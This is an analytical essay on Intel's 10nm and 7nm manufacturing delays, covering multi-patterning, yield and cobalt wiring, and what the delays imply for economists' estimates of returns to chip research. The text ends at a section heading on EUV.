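# Intel's 10nm and 7nm delays: physical difficulty, execution, and the returns to chip research

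## How chip generations are made, and how returns to research are measured

Intel, the American maker of processors for personal computers and servers, led the world in chip manufacturing until the second half of the 2010s. Its 10nm process then arrived about three years late, the 7nm process that followed was also delayed, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took the lead. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. Intel spent far more on research than TSMC did. It spent $13.1 billion on research and development in 2017, according to a ranking by the market-research firm IC Insights, published by EDACafe (2018). That was more than the next four companies in the ranking combined, and about 22% of the semiconductor industry's total. TSMC's *2018 Annual Report* gives NT$80.7 billion for the same year, or roughly $2.7 billion at the exchange rate TSMC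 used for its revenue.

The five-to-one ratio overstates Intel's spending on manufacturing research relative to TSMC's. Intel's *Form 10-K* for 2017, its annual filing with the US securities regulator, lists processor designs, artificial intelligence, 5G and autonomous vehicles as research aims alongside manufacturing. TSMC does no chip design, according to TechSpot. Still, if Intel had spent only a fifth of its research budget on manufacturing, it would have roughly matched TSMC's entire research budget.

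Intel may have been delayed because chips had become too hard to shrink on the old schedule, or because it managed the work badly. The cause matters outside the industry because economists and AI forecasters use the history of chips to estimate how much progress a given amount of research produces. They will count Intel's delay in that estimate if they blame physics, but may want to leave it out if they blame management.

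### Nodes, names and density

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. Engineers coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist, project a pattern onto it through a mask, etch the pattern into the material below, and deposit new material. They repeat this cycle until they have a layer of transistors with more than a dozen layers of metal wiring on top. A process node is one generation of this technology, with its own machines, materials, steps and design rules. Its name is usually a length, such as "10nm", or a label derived from one, such as TSMC's "N7".

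The length once referred to two dimensions on the chip that were nearly equal for a long time, according to Samuel Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*. One was the gate length, the gap between the two ends of a transistor. The other was the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Engineers shrank both by about 30% per generation, and since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, each generation fitted about twice as many transistors into the same area. This regular doubling is called Moore's law, after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore.

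In the mid-1990s gate length and half-pitch began to differ, because chipmakers shortened the gates faster than they shrank other features. Transistors at the 130nm node had 70 nm gates. Later the gates nearly stopped shrinking. In 2011 Intel's 22nm node moved to the FinFET, a transistor in which current runs through an upright fin of silicon. That node had 26 nm gates, a 40 nm half-pitch and fins 8 nm wide.

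By then a name still implied a doubling of density over the previous one, at least in principle. Mark Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, complained in 2017 that some companies had gone on advancing the names even where density had barely risen. Bohr ran process architecture at Intel and had an obvious interest in a yardstick that flattered Intel's nodes, but the complaint was fair and the yardstick is a sensible one. It counts millions of transistors per square millimetre in two common circuits, a small one (a NAND gate, with four transistors) and a large one (a scan flip-flop, which stores a bit):

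density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors / NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors / flip-flop area)

The weights reflect the mix of small and large circuits in a typical design. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* calculates the weighted density of Intel's 10nm process. A NAND gate measures 272 by 162 nm, which comes to 90.8 million transistors per square millimetre. The flip-flop comes to about 121 million, and the weighted total is 102.9 million, close to the 100.8 million that Intel reported. Samuel Moore gives about 100 million for a phone processor at the 7nm node. Intel's 10nm process is therefore about as dense as the foundries' 7nm, but anyone judging by the names alone would place Intel a full generation behind even before its delays.

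Bohr's formula leaves out cache memory, which packs much more tightly than logic. TSMC's 5nm process reached the equivalent of 286 million transistors per square millimetre in a test array of memory cells. Bohr therefore wanted companies to report the size of a memory cell separately. WikiChip Fuse judged Intel's 10nm strong in dense logic but considerably behind the foundries for chips with large caches. Density is a good measure of how small a company has managed to build, but a poor measure of whether the result is worth selling, because it leaves out speed, power, cost and the share of chips that work.

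### Printing lines finer than the light allows

The main obstacle to building smaller is optical. A lens cannot focus light into an arbitrarily fine pattern, and the limit depends on the colour of the light and the width of the cone that the lens collects. ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of lithography machines, gives the rule, which for a pattern of repeated lines reads:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

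The numerical aperture describes how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process. Engineers can lower k1, though not below 0.25, by shaping the illumination, correcting the mask and improving the resist.

From the 2000s onward, the most advanced factories printed with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at a wavelength of 193 nm. A film of water between the lens and the wafer raised the numerical aperture to 1.35. At a k1 of 0.28, which is demanding but workable, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 = 40 nm, and the pitch is about 80 nm. Even a perfect process, with a k1 of 0.25, would only reduce the pitch to 71 nm. Any layer with a finer pitch needs either a different light source or a way around this limit.

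Engineers get around this limit with multi-patterning, which builds one layer out of several operations. In the most direct version, they split the pattern between two masks and print the second set of lines in the gaps of the first. Each exposure stays within the optical limit, and the combined pitch is half that of each exposure. The method requires precise alignment, because if the second exposure lands a few nanometres to one side, every other gap comes out too narrow.

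Spacer patterning avoids that error. Engineers print a set of temporary lines at 80 nm pitch, coat them with a thin film, and etch the film from all horizontal surfaces so that it remains only on the side walls. They then dissolve the temporary lines, and the remaining film forms the new lines. Each temporary line had two side walls, so there are twice as many new lines, at a pitch of 40 nm, and no second exposure had to be aligned with the first. Repeating the process on the new lines reduces the pitch to 20 nm. The two rounds together are called self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP).

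In SAQP, the spacing of the final lines depends on the width of the temporary lines and the thickness of both films. A small drift in any of them makes the gaps alternate between wide and narrow, which engineers call pitch walking. SAQP also produces only long parallel lines. To turn them into circuits, the factory has to cut them in thousands of places using further masks. The openings in these masks must land on the right line when the lines are 20 nm apart.

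Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light improves resolution by shortening the wavelength to 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of the DUV wavelength. At equal k1, the finest line is only about 3.5 times finer, because the first production EUV machines had a numerical aperture of just 0.33. With k1 at 0.4, an easier process than DUV factories were used to running, the half-pitch is 16 nm and the pitch about 33 nm. One EUV exposure can therefore print lines between 33 and 40 nm apart, a range where DUV needs quadruple patterning.

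EUV was slow to arrive because almost everything absorbs this light, including air and glass. The machine therefore has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror absorbs around 30% of the light that hits it, so after eleven reflections only about 2% reaches the wafer. A laser produces the light by vaporising droplets of tin. A machine costs around $180 million, and ASML is the only company that sells one. Each EUV photon also carries about fourteen times the energy of a DUV photon, so a given dose contains about one-fourteenth as many photons. Where few photons land, whether a small hole prints properly or goes missing depends on chance.

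EUV machines were also slower. An EUV machine processed 1,500 wafers a day and a DUV machine 6,000, so EUV matched DUV's speed only on layers that needed four DUV exposures. A company deciding in the mid-2010s whether to wait for EUV had to choose between a DUV process with too many steps and an EUV machine that was still too slow, and neither choice was clearly foolish.

### Yield

A process that can print a fine pattern once still has to print it across a whole wafer, thousands of times a day. Yield is the share of chips that work. If fatal defects fall at random, the number on a chip follows a Poisson distribution with an average of chip area times defect density, and the chance of having none is

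Y = exp(−area × defect density)

A 1 cm² chip yields about 90% at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and 37% at 1 defect per square centimetre. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips free of defects, so the formula slightly underestimates yield, but it is good enough to reason with.

Yield falls exponentially with chip area, so defects reduce the yield of large chips far more than that of small ones. Suppose a new process doubles the density of the old one but still has 1 defect per square centimetre, compared with 0.1 for the old one. A phone chip of 1 cm² shrinks to 0.5 cm². Each square centimetre of wafer gave 0.9 good chips before and now gives 1.2, so the new process is already better for phone chips, leaving aside the higher price of the wafer. A server chip of 4 cm² shrinks to 2 cm². Four square centimetres of wafer gave 0.67 good chips before and now give 0.27, so the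 new process is still too immature for server chips.

Extra steps lower yield because each one can add defects, and the defects accumulate. Most of the damage comes from steps that the factory has not yet mastered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a process has 500 steps and each leaves 0.0002 fatal defects per square centimetre. The total is 0.1, and a 1 cm² chip yields 90%. If multi-patterning adds 100 steps of the same quality, the total rises to 0.12 and the yield falls only slightly, to 89%. If the 100 new steps are unproven and each leaves 0.009 defects, the total is 1 and the yield is 37%.

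The number of new techniques in a node therefore matters a great deal. If four untried techniques would each leave 80% of chips working on their own, using them together leaves 41% working. Diagnosis also gets harder, because a dead chip may have failed for any of four reasons, and every added step lengthens the wait before engineers can see whether a change has helped. Smaller features make these problems worse, because a speck of dust that would have been harmless between two wires at the old pitch joins them at the new one.

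### A law of motion for research

Growth economists have a compact way to describe how technology gets harder to improve. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the methods for fitting an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of the technology, here transistor density or computing power per dollar. I is the research input, measured as research spending divided by researchers' wages so that a pay rise does not count as extra effort. The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the technology improves. If effort stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. The exponent λ measures how well the efforts of researchers working at the same time add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is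 below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results.

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. For A to grow at a steady rate, the rise in I^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β), so λ times the growth rate of I must equal β times the growth rate of A. Therefore r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of I, which is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research input. If density doubled every two years while research input doubled every six, r would be 3.

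Research productivity, the growth rate of A divided by I, is easy to confuse with r, but it can fall steadily even when r is high. With λ at 1 and r at 3, β is one third, and every doubling of density cuts research productivity by 21%. The industry then needs 26% more effort to achieve the next doubling in the same time. At that rate, effort doubles for every three doublings of density.

While people do the research, r is mainly useful to a company or a government for estimating what a larger budget will buy. If the technology supplies its own research effort, r also determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Replacing I with A in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and progress speeds up as the technology improves. With λ at 1, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before if r is 3. If r is one half, each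 takes twice as long as the one before, and progress keeps slowing. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) apply this test to AI systems that would take over the research done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips would run more AI researchers, who would design better chips. They add that r must fall below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits, so any acceleration would be only part of an S-shaped curve.

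Such loops already exist in a weak form. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips powering better chip-design tools, and says that automated AI R&D would differ in how much of the work machines do. The loops can also reinforce one another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors at once and find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. Such forecasts need a value of r, which is usually estimated from historical data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, for algorithms, returns are strong enough for the loop to take off if quality has grown faster than the research inputs behind it.

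The equation is hard to apply to the historical record because, as Erdil and colleagues warn, the right measure of input is often unknown. A narrow measure may miss contributions from neighbouring fields or better equipment, and a broad one may include people who were working on something else. Intel's budget has both problems, since it paid for much besides manufacturing and left out ASML's spending, which also improved Intel's factories. Erdil and colleagues also report that in practice there may be no measure of input that explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

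One of their examples, from the measurement of whole economies, also applies to a single firm. Some growth models split observed productivity into the stock of ideas and a separate term for misallocated resources. An economy that wastes its workers looks less advanced than its knowledge would allow. Similarly, the density of the chips a company has in production depends both on what its engineers could have achieved and on how well the company chose their goals.

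### Three readings of the delay

That split gives three possible explanations for Intel's delays, and each implies something different about the other firms, Intel's later record, and r.

If rising difficulty alone caused the delays, then β was large and Intel ran into the difficulty first because it was ahead. Other firms should then have stalled when they reached about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, whatever choices they made, and Intel should have kept missing dates under any management. The delay would belong in every estimate of r, as clear evidence that research now yields less. However, a firm that reaches the same density later may have better machines, so its avoiding a similar delay counts against this explanation only if it used much the same tools as Intel.

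If bad decisions alone were to blame, firms with ordinary budgets should have passed the same density roughly on time, and Intel should have recovered within a node or two of changing course. The best available chips would have kept improving at the old rate, with TSMC making them. Intel's wasted spending could still distort r, but only if the wasted share grew, because r compares growth rates. A growing share would make research look less productive than it was, and a careful economist would correct for it.

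Physical difficulty and problems of execution may also have made each other worse. In its report for the year its 7nm process entered volume production, TSMC called the extension of Moore's law an "increasingly complex and difficult challenge". The optics and the yield arithmetic support this claim, even though companies have reasons to describe their work as hard. In the same period, Intel told investors that it was staying longer on each node and taking larger steps in density, for the same improvement over time. By the yield formula, this plan was risky because a larger step introduces more unproven techniques at once. It might have delayed Intel by a few months when each technique was easy to master, but could delay it by years when all of them were hard.

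If difficulty did make mistakes more damaging in this way, some firms should have got through by taking smaller steps, others should have failed or given up, and the gap between the best and the rest should have widened from node to node. Intel should have recovered only in part, and only where it tried fewer new things at once. Waste would then grow with difficulty as a regular part of working near the limit, and an economist who removed it from the data would overestimate r, and so how much progress the next doubling of research will bring.

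## Intel's 10nm process, 2013 to 2019

From 1999 to 2011, Intel brought seven new processes into production, one every two years, from 180nm to 22nm (Shilov 2018, *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*). The next, 14nm, came in 2014, after three years instead of two.

In October 2013, Intel said it would start producing Broadwell, its first 14nm processor, in the first quarter of 2014 instead of by the end of 2013. The Register's *Krzanich* (2013) quotes the chief executive, Brian Krzanich: "It's simply a defect density issue." He explained that engineers put fixes into the process in groups, sometimes six or seven at once, and run them through together. In Neowin's *Intel delays 14nm Broadwell processor launch until Q1 2014* (2013), he calls the delay "a small blip in the schedule" and says the problem is solved.

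The trouble with 14nm was probably more than a brief setback. The industry site SemiAccurate concluded from a chart Intel had published that 14nm yields were far below those of 22nm. The chart had no numbers on its vertical axis, and Intel denied that anything was wrong. By July 2015, though, Krzanich was telling investors that Intel's last two nodes had each taken about two and a half years.

*10 nm technology leadership* (Mistry, 2017), a presentation by one of the directors of Intel's process development, gives densities of 15.3 million transistors per square millimetre for Intel's 22nm process and 37.5 million for its 14nm process. The increase was more than 2.4-fold, larger than the doubling Moore's law predicts, and it came after a long wait. Intel planned 10nm the same way, with a large increase in density after a long wait.

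### The schedule

Sources disagree on when Intel first planned to ship 10nm processors. Shilov gives the second half of 2016, Electronic Design's *Intel Resets Clock on 10-Nanometer Manufacturing Process* (2018) gives the first half of 2016, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* gives 2015. Even measured from the latest of these dates, the delay was three years.

On an earnings call in July 2015, Krzanich announced the first year of the 10nm delay, moving the launch of Cannon Lake, the first 10nm processor, to the second half of 2017 (Intel, *Q2 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2015). He said that finer features needed more and more multi-patterning steps, and that the industry had never gone so long without a new lithography technology, since Intel did not expect to use EUV at 10nm. He said the new date was for "millions of units and large volumes", as opposed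 to samples.

Intel's leaders therefore understood the main difficulty almost three years before they blamed it for the yield problem, and they allowed time for it. Krzanich called the delay similar to the one at 14nm and said that Intel's two previous nodes had each taken about two and a half years, so it had planned for the same again. Customers had told him that a predictable date mattered as much as an early one, so Intel filled the gap with a third generation of 14nm processors. The forecast assumed that 10nm would be about as hard as 14nm, which was reasonable only if Intel could build the new process with techniques it already used in production.

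In March 2017 Mistry still described 10nm as "on track" to begin manufacturing in the second half of that year. In January 2018 Intel said it was shipping Cannon Lake in small volumes but would not name a customer. It now expected volume production in the second half of 2018. The chip eventually appeared in a Lenovo laptop in China. AnandTech's *Intel’s 10nm Cannon Lake Silicon Design* describes a dual-core processor of 70.5 square millimetres whose integrated graphics Intel had disabled. The release hardly qualified as a launch by the standard Krzanich had set in 2015.

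In April 2018 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, moved volume production of 10nm chips to 2019 but would not say which half of the year. That July, in Intel's *INTC Q2 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), its head of engineering, Murthy Renduchintala, said he expected personal computers with 10nm chips to be in shops for the 2019 holiday season, and data centre chips to follow "shortly after". Intel met the date for personal computers. Intel (2019) reported in its second-quarter results that Ice Lake, its first 10nm processor for the mass market, was shipping. The server version did not arrive until 2021.

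The chips appeared in the order that the yield formula predicts for a process with too many defects. Intel does not publish its defect rate, but if 10nm still had one fatal defect per square centimetre when Cannon Lake shipped (an invented figure), a chip the size of Cannon Lake would yield 49%, compared with 0.7% for a server chip of 5 square centimetres. The disabled graphics fit the same explanation, because a company can sell a chip with a defect in one part by switching that part off.

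### The design

Intel chose a large increase in density because multi-patterning was expensive. Mistry explained that each extra pass adds to the cost of a wafer, so a company has to fit more transistors onto each wafer to keep the cost per transistor falling. Intel called this approach "hyper scaling". The accounting was sound, but the higher density required finer lines, which needed still more of the expensive patterning.

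The target for 10nm was 2.7 times the density of 14nm. The main dimensions changed as follows:

| Feature | 14nm | 10nm | Patterning at 10nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 42 nm | 34 nm | Quadruple |
| Gate pitch | 70 nm | 54 nm | Double |
| Tightest metal pitch | 52 nm | 36 nm | Quadruple |
| Height of a logic cell | 399 nm | 272 nm | |

Designers assemble a processor from standard logic cells, such as the NAND gate, which all have the same height and whose width is a whole number of gate pitches. The area of a cell therefore shrinks with the product of cell height and gate pitch. Cell height fell to 0.68 of its old value and gate pitch to 0.77, which together reduced the area to 0.53 and raised density 1.9 times. Two changes in cell layout supplied the rest of the reduction. Mistry credited one with a saving of about 10% and the other with about 20%, and 0.53 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.38, close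 to the 0.37 that Intel announced. Without those two changes, density would have risen about 1.9 times, within the range of 1.5 to 2.0 that Krzanich considered normal for the foundries.

#### Fins and gates

The densest cell is 272 nm tall, or eight fins at a pitch of 34 nm. Intel makes the fins by printing lines 136 nm apart, which is easy with DUV light, and then using spacers to halve the spacing twice, first to 68 nm and then to 34 nm. According to WikiChip Fuse, this takes only four more steps than double patterning, three etches and one deposition, with no extra exposure. The fins are about 25% taller than before, so each can carry more current.

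The fins are only about 7 nm wide at half their height, and tall, thin fins bend easily. Dick James, an analyst who studies chips by cutting them open, wrote *Intel Unveils More 10nm Details* (2017) before any 10nm chip was on sale. He had already seen noticeable bending and distortion in some 14nm chips, and he expected taller fins to need tighter control of mechanical stress.

A tighter gate pitch brings the transistors closer together but leaves less room between them for the contacts, the small metal plugs that carry current to and from each transistor. The contacts become narrower, which raises their resistance, and sit closer to the gate, where they can cause a short circuit or slow the transistor by adding capacitance. Intel put a better insulator beside the gate, which it said reduced that capacitance by 10%.

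#### A metal pitch of 36 nm

The choice of metal pitch pushed Intel just past the limit of double patterning. To make wires 36 nm apart with one round of spacers, a factory has to print lines 72 nm apart, a half-pitch of 36 nm. The optical rule then gives

k1 = 36 × 1.35 / 193 = 0.252

and the physical minimum is 0.25. No factory could run a process with so little margin. At a metal pitch of 40 nm the same calculation gives a workable 0.28. James (2017), in *Intel’s 10nm Enigma*, accordingly took about 40 nm as the limit for double patterning. He had worked backwards from Intel's announced cell size before the pitches were public, and found that Intel needed either an unusually short cell or quadruple patterning for its wires. He called both "really ambitious".

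TSMC kept to a wire pitch of 40 nm for its competing N7 process, where a familiar technique was enough. Intel went 4 nm smaller, to 36 nm, and so needed quadruple patterning, which no company had yet used for the wiring of a processor. Intel used it for the two lowest layers of wire, the first at 40 nm and the second at 36 nm. The next four layers, at 44 to 52 nm, needed double patterning, and those above them needed only a single exposure.

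Intel gained room for more connections in a smaller cell. Cutting the lines was riskier than forming them, since the neighbouring wires were only 36 nm away. A misplaced cut leaves two circuits joined or breaks one that should work.

The pitches also created work for the designers. Gates are 54 nm apart and the wires above them are 36 nm apart, a ratio of three to two, so a cell lines up with the wires in some positions but not in others. Intel drew two versions of every cell, one for each case, and had its design software suppliers update their programs to choose between them. According to AnandTech, this increased density by another 5 to 10%.

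#### Cobalt

Copper had been the standard metal for chip wiring since the late 1990s. Intel replaced it with cobalt in the two lowest layers, although cobalt's resistivity is almost four times as high (6.2 microohm-centimetres compared with 1.7).

The switch from copper to cobalt makes sense only for very narrow wires. Copper atoms drift into the surrounding insulator, so manufacturers line each trench with a barrier a few nanometres thick. The barrier conducts badly, and manufacturers have not been able to make it much thinner. In a wire 18 nm wide, a 3 nm barrier on each side would leave only 12 nm for copper. Cobalt needs a barrier of only about 1 nm, which would leave 16 nm. An electron in copper also normally travels almost 40 nm between collisions. In a narrower wire it keeps striking the sides, which raises the resistance. The distance in cobalt is about 8 to 12 nm, so narrowing the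 wire raises its resistance less.

Cobalt's larger benefit is durability. The current in a thin wire gradually pushes the metal atoms along until a gap opens, a process called electromigration. According to WikiChip Fuse, Intel claimed that cobalt improved resistance to electromigration five- to tenfold and halved the electrical resistance of the vertical connections between layers. Intel also replaced tungsten with cobalt in the transistor contacts and reported 60% less electrical resistance along them.

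No mass-produced chip had used cobalt as its wiring metal before. Like any wiring metal, cobalt has to fill trenches a few nanometres wide without leaving a void, and the factory then has to polish it flat without damaging the layer below. Intel had decades of experience doing this with copper and almost none with cobalt. If the process was hard to control, the defects would have appeared in the layers that were also hardest to pattern, and engineers would have had difficulty telling the two causes apart.

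#### Contacts over the active gate

A transistor's gate needs its own contact. In earlier processes, the gate extended past the fins, and the contact sat on this extension, safely away from the contacts on either side of the gate. For 10nm, Intel moved the gate contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which eliminated the need for the extension and made the cell about 10% smaller.

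The gate contact now had to land in a gap between two other contacts. No machine could align it precisely enough, so Intel covered the gate with silicon nitride and the neighbouring contacts with silicon carbide. One etch removes the nitride and leaves the carbide, and another does the reverse, so a hole that is slightly out of place still opens only the intended contact. According to WikiChip Fuse, this adds three steps: an etch, a deposition and a polish.

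This works as long as each etch leaves the other material intact. The gate shorts to its neighbour if the etch cuts through the wrong cap, and has no connection if the etch stops too early. A large processor has billions of gates, and either fault in just one of them can ruin the chip.

#### The single dummy gate

In Intel's 14nm process, each cell had an unused gate, called a dummy gate, at either end. Dummy gates separate neighbouring cells and give the transistors at a cell's edge the same surroundings as those in the middle. Where two cells met, two dummy gates lay side by side. At 10nm, neighbouring cells shared one dummy gate, which saved one gate pitch at each boundary and about 20% of the area.

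The shared gate is temporary. According to James, in *A Quick Look at 14-nm and 10-nm Devices*, it protects the fin while Intel forms the transistors on both sides. Intel then removes the gate and etches down through the fin, leaving a deep trench between the cells.

Transistors at the edge may behave differently from the rest. When cells are this close together, a small alignment error can place a contact near the end of a fin, where its resistance varies. James raised this problem in 2017 and noted that Intel claimed to have solved it with "unique innovations". Samsung made a similar deep cut in its own 10nm process, which went into phones in 2017, so the technique alone is unlikely to have delayed Intel by three years. However, Samsung did not combine it with contacts over the gate or with wires at 36 nm.

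All these features added to the number of masks. SemiWiki estimated in April 2017 that Intel's 10nm process needed 23% more masks than TSMC's 10nm process and about 11% more than TSMC's forthcoming 7nm process, which it expected to be slightly denser than Intel's 10nm. The comparable gap at 14nm had been 6%. These outside estimates predate volume production of Intel's 10nm and TSMC's 7nm, but they suggest that Intel had chosen an unusually complicated way to reach that density.

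### Was it a 2.7-fold step?

The 2.7 figure comes from the densities that Mistry presented in 2017, which were 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre for 10nm and 37.5 million for 14nm. Late in 2018 Intel presented different figures for its older processes. AnandTech's table of them lists 44.67 million for 14nm and 100.76 million for 10nm, which lowers the ratio to 2.26.

The dummy gates probably explain the difference. With two of them a NAND gate is four gate pitches wide, and with a shared one it is three. At the dimensions of 14nm, four pitches give

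4 transistors / (399 nm × 4 × 70 nm) = 35.8 million per square millimetre

and three pitches give 47.7 million. If the other cell in Intel's formula, the flip-flop, has a density of about 40 million, the weighted average is 37.5 million in the first case and 44.6 million in the second. These are almost exactly the two published figures. The second seems to credit 14nm with a shared dummy gate, which by WikiChip Fuse's description it did not have. The 2.7 is then a fair account of the step between the two processes as Intel designed them. The lower ratio shows how much of it would remain if 14nm had already used the same trick.

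Intel probably didn't make its new process look better by comparing it with the later, faster version of 14nm, which had a density of 37.22 million transistors per square millimetre. That version is less dense than the original 14nm because its gate pitch is 84 nm instead of 70, which reduces the density from 44.67 million to 37.22 million (44.67 × 70/84). Its similarity to the 2017 figure appears to be a coincidence.

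Intel attributed its troubles to attempting more at 10nm than it had at 14nm. The 2017 density figures support this, with a 2.7-fold increase at 10nm after a 2.45-fold increase at 14nm, but the later figures contradict it, with a 2.3-fold increase after a 2.7-fold one. Intel's measurements of logic area show the same improvement at both nodes. Its *14 nm technology fact sheet* gives 14nm a scaling factor of 0.37, the same as Mistry gave 10nm, and Design & Reuse reported from an Intel event in September 2017 that the company claimed a 2.7-fold improvement for both.

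The size of the step therefore cannot by itself explain why 14nm was months late and 10nm was years late. Intel achieved the step differently at each node. At 14nm the tightest wires were 52 nm apart, well within reach of double patterning. At 10nm double patterning was no longer enough, and Intel needed quadruple patterning, a new metal and two new cell structures to get the same improvement.

The delay also cancelled the advantage of 10nm's larger density increase. A 2.7-fold increase is 1.43 doublings. If 10nm had entered volume production at the end of 2017, a little over three years after 14nm, Intel's density would have doubled about every 2.2 years. Volume production began in 2019, five years after 14nm, so the doubling time was 3.5 years, or 4.3 years using the lower ratio. Both are markedly longer than the roughly two-year doubling time Intel had maintained for decades.

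Intel's 10nm process did reach the density Intel had promised. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, examined the Cannon Lake processor from the Lenovo laptop. According to TechPowerUp, TechInsights found the promised gate pitch, metal pitch and use of cobalt, and put the density at 100.8 million transistors per square millimeter. Intel could make the chip it had designed, but not in sufficient volume at an acceptable cost.

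### What Intel said went wrong

Krzanich gave his fullest explanation in April 2018, on Intel's *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018). He blamed the poor yield on the amount of multi-patterning in what he called the last technology without EUV, and on too high a target. Intel had aimed for a scaling factor of 2.7, compared with 2.4 at 14nm. "We think we bit off a little too much in this case," he said, adding that 10% could make a great deal of difference. The difference between 2.4 and 2.7 is actually 12.5%. He also called Intel's goal perhaps 20% more aggressive than the foundries', but 2.7 is 35% above the top of the range he gave for them.

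Krzanich said some features needed "four, five, six layers of patterning". Shilov took this to mean up to six exposures per feature. Quadruple patterning with spacers needs only one exposure to form the lines, so the higher numbers probably include the masks that cut the lines. If so, Krzanich was describing the cutting steps, where an alignment error does the most damage.

An analyst asked whether the cell designs themselves were flawed. Krzanich denied it and pointed out that Intel was shipping working chips. He said the transistors performed as expected and Intel only had to reduce defects and costs. This is a reasonable defence against the claim that the design could never work, but shipping a few small processors does not show that Intel could manufacture the design economically.

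Three months later, Renduchintala repeated the 2.7 target but said the difficulty was in "delivering on all the revolutionary modules" that the target required. A module is the group of steps that builds one part of the chip, such as a contact. His phrase covers more than patterning and could easily include the cobalt wires or the new gate contacts, but he did not name any specific modules.

He also said that the strength of Intel's 14nm products was "to some degree" influencing the timing of 10nm. Intel had improved their performance by more than 70% since their launch. Krzanich had similarly said in April that 14nm gave Intel "breathing room". A company without a good product to sell in the meantime might have launched 10nm sooner and accepted a lower profit. Some of the three-year delay was therefore a commercial choice, though Intel would not have faced that choice if the yield had been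 good.

Krzanich left in June 2018 over a relationship with an employee. His successor, Bob Swan, who had been Intel's chief financial officer, said that Intel had a record of "defying the odds" and had set itself "a more and more aggressive goal" just as the work was becoming more difficult (Pressman, 2019, *Intel’s New CEO Blames Years-Long Chip Delay on Being Too ‘Aggressive’*). Swan blamed Intel's confidence in its past success, whereas Krzanich had given roughly equal weight to the target and the tools.

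Both men had reasons to prefer these explanations. Excessive ambition is more flattering to a company than most other faults, and Swan was describing decisions made before he became chief executive. Their accounts still deserve some weight because they agree with the published design and with what Krzanich said about multi-patterning in 2015, when he had no failure to excuse. They explain little about how Intel set the target or why it kept that target after the first delay.

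Observers outside Intel have also suspected the gate contacts and cobalt. The evidence on the contacts is thin. AnandTech cited a report that they were less reliable than Intel had hoped, and its own unnamed sources said that those in Cannon Lake seemed to work only at very low or very high power. If that is right, Krzanich was wrong to say that performance was in line. But Intel never confirmed it, and it concerns a first version that Intel made in small numbers. The case against cobalt is even weaker and rests mostly on its novelty. Intel published good results for cobalt, but only for wires that worked, and it gave no defect rate. Intel's account of its materials was also incomplete, because it did not mention the ruthenium that TechInsights detected in the lower layers.

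Intel has confirmed that heavy multi-patterning caused defects and that its density target made them worse. It has also acknowledged trouble with new modules in general, but the claim that one particular module made the process fail remains a guess.

### Repair

Some analysts wondered whether Intel should abandon 10nm and go straight to 7nm. Krzanich rejected the idea in April 2018 because he expected the lessons of 10nm to carry over and roughly 80% of the equipment could serve the next node or the previous one. He said the fixes were a series of improvements to lithography, cleaning and other steps, meant to raise yield, not performance. Intel had already identified them, he said, but needed time to introduce and qualify them. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Intel had therefore not yet proved them in volume production. It also reported that the manufacturing group had new leadership.

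Intel introduced the improved process in stages. Cannon Lake used the first version and Ice Lake used the second, called 10nm+. In 2017 Intel projected that transistors in both versions would use less power than those in its latest 14nm process but would be slower, and that only the third version would be faster. An engineer designing the fastest possible desktop processor therefore had little reason to move to 10nm in 2019, even if the yield had been perfect.

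Further revisions made the process good enough for large server chips and fast desktop processors by 2021. That year Intel renamed the last version Intel 7, a name in line with the foundries' comparable 7nm processes. Intel's factories were still producing Intel 7 wafers in the second quarter of 2026, according to Intel (2026).

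## Intel's late move to EUV and the 7nm delay

Krzanich blamed the poor yield of 10nm on multi-patterning, which Intel was using because it lacked a better tool. Intel had paid to get that tool sooner. In July 2012, it announced that it would put €3.3 billion into ASML to bring forward the company's next machines by as much as two years (Intel, 2012). It agreed to buy 15% of ASML for €2.5 billion and to contribute €829 million to its research over five years.

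Only a third of the research money, €276 million, was for EUV. The other €553 million was for machines that could handle wafers 450 mm across instead of 300 mm. Krzanich, then Intel's chief operating officer, expected the larger wafers to make each chip 30 to 40% cheaper, as earlier increases in wafer size had done. The industry later dropped the idea and still uses 300 mm wafers.

TSMC and Samsung joined the same programme. TSMC invested about $1.4 billion, according to eWeek, which covered a 5% stake in ASML and a contribution to its research. Samsung's shares cost roughly €500 million, judging by the total ASML raised from Samsung and Intel together. Intel was by far the largest investor, but ASML remained free to sell the resulting machines to anyone. ASML's chief executive said at the time that Intel's money would benefit every chipmaker.

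### A light source five years late

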